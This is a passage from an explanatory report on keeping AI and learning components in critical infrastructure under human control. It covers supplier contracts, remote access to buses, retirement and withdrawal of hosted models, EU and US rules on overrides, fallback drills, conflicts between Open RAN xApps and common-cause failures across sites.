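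CISA also suggests asking whether the product can run on site or without continuous internet access. The contract should state which functions will continue without a connection and for how long. For example, it might require the battery to keep forecasting and stay within its limits for 30 days offline, using seasonal averages in place of the weather service. Licence checks can prevent this, since software that must renew its licence online every week will stop after a week offline. The operator can test for this before accepting delivery by unplugging the network cable for longer than the licence period.

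Finally, CISA wants the operator to control when AI features are on. To be usable, the off setting must work without a supplier's password and leave the battery's other functions running. Using it should not void the warranty, and the next update should not turn the feature back on.

CISA's six terms do not include a right to postpone an update. Without one, a supplier could replace a model the day after the operator finished testing it.

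### What a small operator can obtain

A large buyer can make these terms a condition of its tender, but a rural cooperative that wants three batteries may have to accept the standard contract. If a supplier has 400 customers of equal size, each provides 0.25% of its sales, and negotiating special terms with one of them could cost more than the order earns. Forty of those customers using the same draft contract would together provide 10%. They have the most leverage before they sign, because replacing an installed battery usually costs more than tolerating a bad clause.

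An operator can also protect itself without the supplier's agreement. It can put its own meter on the transformer, block the battery's outside connections at its own firewall and practise running the battery by hand. It can also buy a battery that runs on a fixed timetable instead of a model, and CISA advises operators to consider established technology before more complex AI.

### Remote access and the Oslo buses

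Remote access lets a supplier repair equipment quickly. If a supplier finds a dangerous software fault in 300 buses, it can send the correction to all of them overnight. Two technicians working separately, at an hour per bus, would need about 19 working days. But the supplier, or an intruder who took over its update server, could send a faulty update or a stop command to all the buses just as quickly over the same connection.

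Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo and the neighbouring county of Akershus, investigated this risk in 2025. The case concerns remote access in general, not a learning component. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* describes tests of a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL inside a mountain, where no outside signal could reach them.

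The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the air, but Yutong had direct digital access to its bus for updates and diagnostics. It could also reach the control system for the battery and power supply through a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concluded that the manufacturer could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures out. Experts also found vulnerabilities in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use, and the provider has since dealt with them.

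Yutong disputes the risk, saying in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* that it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control. Ruter, however, was asking what Yutong's access makes possible, not how the company uses it. An intruder can ignore the approval requirement if it is only a company procedure, but the protection is much stronger if the bus itself rejects any update the operator has not approved.

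Some of the press claimed more than Ruter did. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) cites a German outlet's claim that the investigation showed 850 Yutong buses in Norway could be controlled and stopped from China. Ruter tested one Yutong bus and did not report any misuse of the connection.

Ruter's response relied largely on equipment under its own control. The bus had only one route between its critical systems and the outside world, so it was easy to isolate. Ruter began introducing a way to delay incoming signals and examine updates before they reach the bus. It is also developing firewalls and tightening its requirements for future purchases. Ruter wants to act before the next generation of buses arrives, because their systems will be more integrated and harder to isolate.

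Delaying an update to a learning component would help less if the operator could only inspect the file. The operator would need to run the new version on recorded cases during the delay. Blocking updates permanently keeps out urgent corrections too.

As a compromise, the operator can keep the supplier's connection closed, open it for one job at a time, and record everything the supplier does. CISA recommends that operators send data out of the control network without giving outsiders permanent access to the network, and route any new remote connection through their existing security checkpoints. Opening the connection for each job requires someone to be available, even at night, and any delay in opening it delays the repair.

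### When another firm hosts the model

Some products send requests to a general-purpose language model on another firm's servers. The product's supplier may then have as little control over the model as the operator does. The host can retire the model, change it or withdraw it suddenly.

#### Planned retirement

Microsoft sells access to models from several developers through its Foundry service. It normally retires a production model 18 months after launch, gives at least 60 days' notice and grants no extensions. It can give shorter notice for security or compliance problems. A battery that lasts 15 years would last as long as ten such models in succession.

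Many customers get an automatic upgrade to a different model when theirs is retired. On 31 March 2026, Microsoft moved users of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o on its regional service to GPT-5.1. Replacements usually appear on Microsoft's global service about 90 days before a retirement, but GPT-5.1 was not on the regional service until the upgrade, so customers whose rules kept their data in one region could not test it there beforehand. Customers can decline automatic upgrades, but then their applications stop working on the retirement date.

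Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, also gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, according to its *Model deprecations*. An earlier, undated version gave a general notice period of at least six months. Sixty days is short for a careful release. A 30-day trial like the one described for the battery stations would use up half of that time, and after the retirement date the operator cannot roll back to the old model if the new one performs badly.

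A company between the developer and the customer can withdraw a model before the developer does. GitHub (2026) announced on 31 July that it would remove Claude Opus 4.6 from its programming assistant Copilot on 1 September, although Anthropic's schedule keeps the model available until at least February 2027. GitHub removed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same day, except for individual subscribers on annual plans.

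A product can stop working if its operator ignores a notice that a model is being retired. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of its automation platform that workflows using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date.

#### Silent changes

Hosts can also change a model without telling customers. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists safety updates, lower costs and changes to infrastructure among the reasons. For example, a host can save memory by quantizing a model, which means storing its parameters with less precision.

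*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a way to detect such changes. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. The researchers sent the same short request every hour and recorded these probabilities, which should vary little if nothing has changed. They tracked 189 access points from 10 hosts for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes at 29 of them. Two hosts, Lambda and Nebius AI, replied that they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

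These detections are statistical, and a change in probabilities does not show that the answers got worse. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The method works only where hosts reveal the probabilities, so this does not prove that closed models change less often. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* presents a method that needs only the model's answers and reports testing it on 131 access points. When such a test detects a change, an operator can rerun its own cases to find out whether the change matters.

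#### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that an export-control order barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled the model for every customer. All its other models except the related Mythos 5 stayed available.

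GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day. Vercel told users of AI Gateway, its service for connecting applications to various models, that it did not know if or when access would return (*Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*). Both companies still offered other Claude models.

These notices show that customers lost access, but not that any infrastructure service failed. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) predicted a limited economic impact in Europe because companies had had little time to build on the model. A similar order against a model in use for a year could do much more damage.

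Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 19 days, although customers of some cloud platforms waited longer. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the model came back with a new safety filter that flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. The service sends a blocked request to an older model, Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. A company that tested its product in June would have needed to test it again in July.

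A host's terms can also override a customer's preferred limits on data use, as they did with Fable 5. Anthropic keeps the model's requests and answers for up to 30 days to check for misuse, which does not happen with the other Claude models in Copilot. Copilot's business customers had to accept the retention before their staff could use Fable 5.

CISA warned operators in 2025 that foreign suppliers may have to obey their own governments against a customer's interests. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that researchers disagree about the remedy. Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could match models like Fable 5 and would secure access through contracts, backed by trade policy. A contract with Anthropic alone would probably not have prevented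 the June withdrawal, because the company was obeying a government order.

### Hosted models and fixed versions on site

An operator can avoid several of these problems by running a fixed version of a model on its own computers.

| | Hosted model | Fixed version on site |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | The host decides | The operator decides |
| Withdrawal | Possible at short notice | Keeps running if the licence and software allow it |
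| Connection | Necessary for every request | Unnecessary |
| Repairs | The host can act quickly for everyone | The operator has to install them |
| Capability | Access to the strongest models | Limited by the operator's hardware and the models it can obtain |
| Staff | Few specialists | People to maintain and secure the system |

A fixed version is the better choice for the battery's load forecast, because the model is small, the task is narrow and a lost connection must not stop the forecast. A hosted model makes more sense for summarising maintenance reports, where a day's delay does little harm and a more capable model may save staff a lot of work.

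A model run on site can still drift, and if nobody updates it, it may keep a known security flaw for years. An operator can generally keep using an open-weight model it has already downloaded, but may have no newer one to replace it with. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen warned in The Decoder's article that nobody should count on companies to keep releasing open-weight models.

Customers who stay with a hosted model need an alternative they have already tested. On 16 July 2026, a fault at the provider of Fable 5 caused errors with the model in GitHub Copilot for about four and a half hours. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) gives an average error rate of 1.4% and a peak of 30.85%. The service recovered only after the provider dealt with the fault, but users could switch to another model in the meantime. An operator's alternative should come from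 a different provider or run on site, so that one outage or government order does not remove both models.

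## Legal duties and official guidance

A legal duty binds a supplier whatever the contract contains, so it may help a small operator that cannot negotiate better terms. Few official documents on AI in infrastructure create such duties. The EU's AI Act and Machinery Regulation do, as does a short Montana law. The guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is advice that an operator can legally ignore.

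### When a model is high-risk

The AI Act places most of its duties on high-risk systems. It usually calls the supplier the "provider" and the operator the "deployer". Under Annex III, a model in infrastructure is high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A model that is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or is itself the product, is high-risk if the EU rules listed in Annex I require an independent assessment of that product.

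In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a law firm's commentary, points out that the second criterion can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety. But the Omnibus excludes systems that serve only non-safety aspects of performance, efficiency or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

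The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* in May 2026, before the Omnibus was final. The Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), another law firm's briefing, describes two conditions for high-risk status in the draft that exclude many infrastructure systems. The system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the operator must be a "critical entity", designated by its government under a separate EU directive. A rural cooperative without that designation could run the same battery controller as a national grid company and have none of the high-risk duties. Operators need not tell suppliers about their status and can instead ask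 for a compliant product in their procurement documents, so a supplier may not know which customers make its product high-risk.

### A grid controller and a channel predictor

Suppose a designated grid company buys the transformer battery. If the supplier sells the model as protection against overloads, that purpose makes it a safety component. If the supplier sells the same model to cut energy costs, the classification depends on what a failure could do. In the earlier example, a bad forecast made the battery charge at the evening peak and overload the transformer.

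The law does not make clear whether a risk to property alone makes an optimisation system high-risk. The general definition covers danger to "persons or property", but the rule that brings optimisation systems back into scope refers only to "health and safety". A supplier could argue that a cost-saving controller is not high-risk if it can burn out a transformer but cannot injure anyone, while a regulator could reply that a power cut in winter endangers health.

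Limits outside the model can also affect the classification. According to McCann FitzGerald, the draft guidelines exclude demand forecasts for grid optimisation if separate systems handle the core safety functions, and predictive maintenance on gas pipelines if the existing safety systems work independently. The supplier therefore has a good case for exclusion if the battery's power electronics block every command that would overload the transformer. Exclusion rewards a sound design, but it also removes the legal duty to provide an override for the model. Other laws then determine whether anyone must test the block.

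A component can be high-risk even if it never sends a command. The draft includes systems that look for anomalies in grid data to monitor load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but McCann FitzGerald expects the exemption to be of little use here, because a system that directly protects infrastructure does more than that.

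The radio-channel predictor is easier to classify, and it is almost certainly not high-risk. It runs in a phone, which falls under the EU radio equipment rules listed in Annex I, but its purpose is to aim a signal, and if it fails, the base station can return to ordinary channel reports. The Omnibus also excludes products that need an independent assessment only because of risks such as radio interference that do not affect health and safety. On the network side, the draft guidelines exclude network optimisation and load prediction. The predictor's monitoring and fallback therefore depend on technical standards and contracts.

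A component that saves energy by switching off cells is harder to classify. In Sharma's example, it would have removed the only emergency coverage in an area. That failure could endanger health and safety, which would make the component high-risk under the Omnibus. It might not be high-risk under the draft guidelines, because it does not protect the physical network. The Commission could resolve this conflict in the final guidelines.

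### Dates, standards and guidelines

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for Annex I. The Omnibus postponed both dates:

| Group | Examples | When the duties apply |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III | Safety components in electricity supply or road traffic | 2 December 2027 |
| Products in Annex I, Section A | Medical devices, lifts | 2 August 2028 |
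| Products in Annex I, Section B | Cars, aircraft and now machinery | Mostly through each sector's own rules |

The battery controller belongs to the December 2027 group if it is high-risk at all.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type of system, so a supplier that lawfully sells one battery controller in November 2027 can keep selling identical ones for years without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The exemption gives suppliers a reason not to improve old designs, such as a controller with a poor stop function, because a significantly changed design would have to meet the Act. The Omnibus does not specify whether ordinary retraining counts as a significant change in design.

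The delay happened partly because the harmonised standards were late, and the EU still gave their absence as a reason in July 2026. If a supplier follows such a standard, its system is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. European standards bodies released a draft on quality management for public comment in October 2025, and another draft covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Until the oversight standard is available, each supplier has to decide how much evidence of a working stop function is enough.

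The classification guidelines are late too. According to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*, they were due on 2 February 2026. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, reports that the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. Guidance on combining the AI Act with product rules is due by 1 August 2027, and guidance on monitoring after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

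### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 requires suppliers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition that includes the 2026 changes, lists what the supplier must enable a supervisor to do. The examples for the battery are invented:

| The supervisor must be able to | Example for the battery |
|---|---|
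| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | The manual states that the training data included no ski resorts, and the screen shows recent forecast errors |
| Remain aware of over-reliance | The screen shows how often the model's proposals were wrong this month |
| Interpret the output correctly | The forecast comes with a range as well as a single number |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | She can reject a discharge or enter her own setting |
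| Intervene or stop the system | A button withdraws the model and brings the system to a safe state |

The supplier can build these measures into the system, where technically feasible, or specify measures for the operator to carry out. Both kinds must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and how the operator uses it.

Article 14 sets no time limit for stopping a system. If the transformer tolerates an overload for 15 minutes, a stop procedure that takes 20 is too slow. A regulator could object that such oversight is not effective, but would have to work out the deadline from the equipment's tolerances. The article requires a halt in a safe state but does not mention a fallback, which a supplier would need wherever stopping is unsafe, as with the battery. The duty on over-reliance is even weaker, because a supervisor can be aware of automation bias and still accept wrong proposals.

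Article 9 also requires the supplier to test a high-risk system before sale, against metrics and thresholds set in advance, and to ensure that it meets the design requirements, including those in Article 14. The supplier therefore needs some evidence that the stop function works. But the Act does not require the supplier to repeat the test at the operator's site or with the operator's staff. Suppliers of infrastructure systems generally assess themselves, so a system may go into service without an outsider checking the test.

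### The operator's duties and incident reports

Under Article 26, the operator must follow the supplier's instructions and assign supervision to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. An operator that wants to detect seasonal drift should keep them longer, because six months of logs are not enough to compare one winter's performance with the last.

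If the operator has reason to believe that a system presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must stop using the system and inform the supplier and the authorities. In practice, the operator therefore needs a fallback, although Article 26 does not require it to have one or to practise using it.

The Omnibus weakened a separate duty on training. Suppliers and operators previously had to take measures to ensure, as far as possible, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now must take measures to support that knowledge, but do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires supervisors to be trained.

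Article 72 requires the supplier to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life after sale. The Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for the supplier's monitoring plan, but the Omnibus replaced it with a voluntary one. Suppliers can therefore choose measures that suit their products, but they could also choose measures that rarely reveal a problem, and regulators may find it harder to compare plans.

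Article 73 requires suppliers to report serious incidents to national authorities. The deadline is normally 15 days after the supplier learns of the incident, but 10 days for a death and 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An operator that identifies a serious incident must inform the supplier immediately, and then the authorities.

If the battery model destroys the transformer, the supplier would probably have to report it within 15 days as serious harm to property. A four-hour power cut that causes no lasting damage is harder to classify, because it may be serious without being irreversible. The directive on critical entities separately requires a first notice of major disruptions, generally within 24 hours, but its reporting rules do not focus on the model or its supervision.

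Near misses usually fall outside Article 73's duty to report serious incidents. If a stop button fails but the load happens to drop before the transformer overheats, nothing has been damaged, so the supplier does not have to report the failure. Near misses could provide much more evidence about overrides than accidents do, because there are probably many more of them.

### Machinery that changes its behaviour

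The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), applies from 20 January 2027. It has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", including those that use machine learning for a safety function, such as a warehouse robot that learns when to slow down near people. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". An adaptive component clearly fits the term, but a manufacturer could argue that a frozen component does not, because its behaviour stops evolving before sale.

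In the risk assessment, the manufacturer must consider how the machine is meant to change after sale. The warehouse robot's control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space, whatever it learns. Learning must not change the settings of a safety function in a way that could create a hazard. The software must record data on safety-related decisions and keep them for a year. It must also be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

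If self-evolving software performs a safety function, an independent body must assess that part of the machine before sale. This is stricter than the AI Act, which usually allows self-assessment for infrastructure. Most machines also need an emergency stop available in every operating mode. Machines are exempt if a stop would not reduce the risk.

Before the Omnibus, the robot's safety component could also have been subject to the AI Act's full high-risk requirements. The Omnibus moved machinery to Section B of Annex I, so most of the Act no longer applies directly to machinery. EUROGIP, a French organisation that deals with occupational risks, describes this as a sector-specific approach that removes overlapping technical obligations.

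The Commission must now add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on design, quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can show compliance by using the AI Act's harmonised standards, once available. From January 2027 until the new requirements take effect, the Machinery Regulation's existing rules on self-evolving behaviour will apply without those additions.

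The list of rules to copy does not include Article 26. A factory that uses the robot may therefore have no AI-specific duty to assign a competent supervisor with authority to intervene. Workplace safety law still requires employers to train workers and keep equipment safe, but it was not written for learning components.

### State laws, NERC and NIST

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 (Senate Bill 212) mainly limits the state's power to restrict private computing, but it also covers critical infrastructure that an AI system controls wholly or partly. The bill's original title referred to requiring shutdowns, but the final law requires only that the operator develop a reasonable risk management policy after deploying the system. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and a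 plan prepared under federal requirements is sufficient.

A Montana operator can therefore put the system into service before writing the policy, and the law does not require the operator to show that staff can disconnect the AI. Ohio legislators introduced a similar bill in 2025. California's Senate Bill 833, also from 2025, proposed requiring a person to review and approve AI actions before they take effect in critical infrastructure run by state agencies. Without exceptions, such a rule would not work for a component as fast as the battery controller.

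The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the high-voltage grid. It also publishes non-binding advice, such as its 2024 white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time grid operations, which covers how AI could support control-room staff and what risks it might create. The later guidance from CISA and the planned guidance from NIST are also voluntary and cover more sectors.

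An older NERC standard, EOP-008, is a better model for testing an override, although it concerns the loss of a control centre, not AI. It requires transmission operators and certain other grid organisations to test their backup arrangements every year, record how long the changeover takes, and show that the backup works for at least two continuous hours.

*Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced in April 2026 that NIST would develop a version of its AI framework for critical infrastructure. The planned profile is meant to help operators choose risk management practices and explain their requirements to developers. The note's examples include robots with predictable fail-safe controllers, and optimisation systems that degrade gracefully and alert supervisors when conditions become difficult. The note also identifies a need for rigorous testing.

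Sheh and Stanley asked industry, regulators and researchers to contribute to the profile, so their note describes a plan and does not tell operators how to test a fallback. The finished profile could have some legal effect in Montana, where operators must consider NIST's framework or a similar one. If the profile recommended a yearly drill, an operator that ignored that advice might find it harder to defend its policy as reasonable.

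### The December 2025 guidance

CISA wrote its guidance with the FBI, the US National Security Agency's AI security centre and the national cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP, Cisco and several security companies contributed. CISA says every action under the guidance is voluntary.

CISA advises that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". The main concern is reliability, since a language model can produce a false but plausible reading or explanation and pass it to the control room. The advice does not rule out using a language model to summarise maintenance reports, provided nobody treats the summary as a safety check.

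CISA is less strict about other kinds of AI. It advises operators to limit AI's active control without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays. But it also lists load balancing by local controllers as a possible use. The advice therefore makes most sense if people approve changes to the control logic and automatic limits check individual commands. CISA suggests adding points for human intervention when AI updates that logic, such as when a safety threshold is crossed or another sensor gives a conflicting reading.

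Operators should also set thresholds for returning to a system without AI. CISA gives no numbers, so a grid company has to choose its own. It might switch the battery to its timetable if the average forecast error stays above 8% for an hour. This would catch a bad forecast but react too slowly to an overload, so the company would need a separate threshold for the load itself that triggers sooner.

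CISA expects that software safety thresholds can shift from fixed values towards anomaly detection as operators gain experience. Anomaly detection could reveal faults that a fixed limit misses. But if the detector is a learned model, it can drift too, so it would be safer to keep the fixed limits and add the detector.

CISA advises operators to test AI on separate equipment before using it in production, and to include ways of bypassing or replacing it in their safety and incident procedures. It does not set a schedule for practising the bypass or a maximum time for completing it. It also warns that current AI standards mostly suit office computing, which leaves operators with little technical detail for setting the schedule and time limit themselves.

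### Must the override be shown to work?

| Document | Designer | Operator | Must someone show that the override works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (binding for high-risk systems) | Build in means of oversight and test before sale | Assign trained supervisors and suspend a risky system | Before sale, but no regular drill |
| Machinery Regulation (binding) | Fit an emergency stop to most machines and have self-evolving safety functions assessed | Mostly a matter for workplace law | Before sale, sometimes to an independent body |
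| Montana's law (binding) | No specific duty | Write a risk management policy | No |
| NERC's EOP-008 (binding, not specific to AI) | No specific duty | Test the backup for the control centre every year | Yes, but only for the control centre |
| CISA guidance (voluntary) | Disclose AI features to the operator | Set thresholds and provide a fallback without AI | Recommends testing, but sets no drill |
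| Sheh and Stanley's note (plan for voluntary guidance) | Not yet specified | Not yet specified | Not yet |

A test before sale says little about an override ten years later. The fallback in the earlier example, with one hidden fault every five years on average, was out of order about 10% of the time with a yearly test. If it worked on delivery and nobody tested it again during the battery's 15-year life, the average would be

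1 − (1 − e^(−0.2 × 15)) / (0.2 × 15) ≈ 0.68

so it would be out of order about 68% of the time, although the exact figure depends on the assumed fault rate.

Requiring the same drill of every operator has drawbacks. Withdrawing a working model can cause an outage, and a cooperative with three batteries has fewer staff for drills than a national grid company. A regulator could let operators choose the date and method, and require more frequent tests only where a failure would do serious harm. Operators could also do part of the test in a simulator, although that would not reveal a broken switch on the real equipment.

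A grid company could adapt the NERC test without waiting for a new law. On a mild day, its staff could take the battery model offline, record how long the timetable program takes to assume control, and run the battery on the timetable for two hours. Some tests should include the evening peak, when the model may already have emptied the battery.

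## Limits of control as systems evolve

Engineers design overrides and limits for the system as it exists at the time. Operators then connect more load, add other components, copy the same model to more sites and give language models access to tools, so the original controls may no longer be adequate. In a drill, for example, every switch may work and the timetable program may take over on schedule, but part of the town may still lose power because demand has outgrown what the timetable can handle.

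### Dependence on the model

Suppose a regional grid carries 70% of its maximum load when the company installs a model to manage its batteries and switches. The fallback, a set of fixed schedules, can support 80%, so staff can turn the model off without anyone losing power. Because the model makes better use of the lines, the company connects new customers instead of building more of them. If the load grows by 3 points a year, it passes 80% in the fourth year and 95% in the ninth. At 95%, switching the model off sheds

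95 − 80 = 15 points

of service, or about 16% of what customers are using. Each new connection was reasonable, and nobody ever decided to give up the off switch.

The supervisor's decision also gets harder. At 70%, she can withdraw the model on a vague suspicion, but at 95%, withdrawing it is certain to reduce performance by 15 points. If a real fault would lose 50 points over the same period, she should withdraw the model only when the chance of a real fault exceeds 15/50, or 30%. A single alarm from a detector with many false alarms will not raise the chance that high, so she has to wait for more evidence, and the time condition may not allow the delay.

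The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not yet know its effects. By the time they do, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In the example, engineers can easily switch the model off in the first year, when they have seen few of its rare faults, but they do not know those faults well until the ninth. Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve this and recommended choosing options that are easy to reverse.

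Dependence can extend to planning as well as daily operation. Stewart and colleagues note that a data centre's demand follows its computing work, not the weather or the time of day, so the traditional forecasting variables are poor predictors of it. They expect the number of choices to exceed what people can process, and they worry that planners will need AI to design the grid while losing their understanding of it. This is the judgement of power-system specialists and is not based on measurements, but it points to a kind of dependence that a two-hour drill would not detect.

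The most direct countermeasure is to limit the load to what the fallback can support. That may be too strict, because some customers will accept interruptions for a lower price. If they account for 10 points of load, the company can let load reach 90% and still withdraw the model without breaking any promises. The company can also divide the grid into districts that staff can switch separately. With ten equal districts, withdrawing the model from one sheds only 1.5 points of load, which helps if the fault is local. In every case, the company has to remeasure the fallback's capacity at peak load each year, since schedules go out of date and staff lose practice.

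### Components that work against each other

Mobile networks provide the best measurements of conflict between components. In an open radio access network (Open RAN), an operator can buy control applications from different suppliers and run them on the same base stations. Those called xApps act within 10 milliseconds to 1 second, and those called rApps act more slowly. One application may raise a transmitter's power to improve coverage while another lowers it to save energy.

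Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, tested two xApps on a real 5G cell with three phones. Both divided the cell's capacity between a priority group of users and an ordinary group. One gave more to the group with more phones, and the other always split it evenly. With one phone in each group, both gave each group 50%, so there was no conflict. When a second phone joined the priority group, the first xApp calculated about 58% for that group, while the other still calculated 50%. Each recalculated every ten seconds and overwrote the other's setting.

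The researchers ran the experiment ten times without protection and ten times with software that detected the conflict and rejected the even-split xApp's commands. The standard deviation of download speed averaged 2.96 megabits per second without protection and 0.65 with it, which is 78% lower. Even the steadiest unprotected run varied more than the least steady protected one. Average speed rose from 14.2 to 15.1 megabits per second with protection, but individual runs differed by far more than that, so the experiment does not show that the conflict made the network slower overall.

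A safety filter on each xApp would have accepted all of these commands, because 50% and 58% are both harmless. Both xApps followed simple published formulas, so xApps can conflict without machine learning. Conflict between learned components would be harder to foresee, because nobody could work out from a formula that a third phone would start it.

The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the Open RAN specifications, uses the term "direct conflict" for cases where two applications change the same setting. Always favouring one application works for these conflicts. In an indirect conflict, the applications change different settings that have a known connection. For instance, a transmitter's power setting has no effect if another application has switched the radio off. An implicit conflict arises from a connection that is not obvious, so software that compares commands cannot find it. According to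 *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler* (2025), the Alliance has published a specification on detecting, resolving and avoiding conflicts.

Timing determines which application has more influence. Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN*, point out that two applications acting at the same rate can make a setting oscillate, whereas a much faster one simply prevails. They estimate each application's influence from the interval τ between its commands:

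weight = (1/τ) / (sum of 1/τ over all applications)

If one application acts every 0.1 seconds and the other every 5 seconds, the weights are 10/10.2 and 0.2/10.2, or about 98% and 2%. The slower application may appear to be working in its own log because the network accepted every command, even though almost none of them lasted.

An operator can use these weights to predict a conflict from recordings of each application running alone. *PACIFISTA* (2024) describes software that makes such recordings in a test environment, including for applications trained by reinforcement learning. Ten applications need ten recordings, while testing every pair would take 45 trials, each repeated at several combinations of speeds. But the prediction assumes that an application behaves much the same when another is running. A component that learns from the other's actions would break that assumption, and so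 might a frozen one that runs under conditions that never arose when it ran alone.

Intervening in every conflict also has drawbacks, because some disappear by themselves. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) proposes software that determines whether to intervene. It predicts the weakest signal in the cell after both commands and allows a margin for error based on its past errors. In the paper's example, the signal must stay above −95 dBm (a measure of received power, where numbers closer to zero mean a stronger signal), and the margin is 3.36 decibels. One xApp's command would raise power by 1 decibel and the other's would lower it by 1, so the predicted signal equals the present one.

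| Present signal | Range after the margin | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| −90 dBm | −93.36 to −86.64 | Allow both commands |
| −95 dBm | −98.36 to −91.64 | Hold back the power cut and wait for the next reading |
| −102 dBm | −105.36 to −98.64 | Block the power cut |

If the situation is still unclear after a set number of readings, the software allows only the part of the cut that fits within the margin. At −92.5 dBm, it allows 14% of the requested 1 dB cut.

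In a simulation with 13 base stations and 117 phones, the method reduced unnecessary interventions by 30% with about the same energy efficiency as a fixed priority. It was 2.6% more energy-efficient than no intervention. Wadud and colleagues give a statistical guarantee for the signal, which holds as long as future prediction errors resemble past ones. Drift undermines that condition, so the margin needs monitoring like any other learned quantity.

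Most operators would benefit from sending all commands for a shared setting through one program that can compare them. Where components affect one another through the physical system, the operator needs a limit on the shared quantity itself, such as the total load on a cable that several batteries use.

### The same model at many sites

Suppose a grid company has 20 transformer stations and each can take on an extra 25% of a normal station's load. If four stations fail, the other 16 can carry their load, since 16 × 0.25 = 4. Five failures are too many. Each station's model fails on one day in 100.

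If failures at the 20 stations are independent, five or more stations fail on the same day about once in 2,000 years. If all 20 run the same model and their failures share a single cause, such as an unfamiliar weather pattern, they all fail together three or four times a year. The average number of failures per station is the same in both cases, so a supplier could quote the same reliability figure for both.

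Reliability engineers often assume that some share of failures, called β, has a common cause. If β is 10%, all 20 stations would fail together on one day in 1,000, or about once in three years. Almost all of the risk to the region therefore comes from this small share of failures.

In 2025, a faulty feature file reached Cloudflare's whole network within minutes, and one power cut led many Waymo cars to request help at the same time. These cases illustrate how a single cause can affect many systems at once, but they do not establish how often learned components in power grids fail together. A realistic value of β, the share of failures that have a common cause, is unknown for a load forecast.

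A shared failure can also spread between services. Sharma and Pursiainen describe electricity and communications as hubs from which a small disturbance can reach other infrastructure. Stewart and colleagues write that grid companies are moving some operational software to cloud data centres, which need power from the grid. A company that runs its forecasts there could lose them in a blackout, when its staff need them to restore supply.

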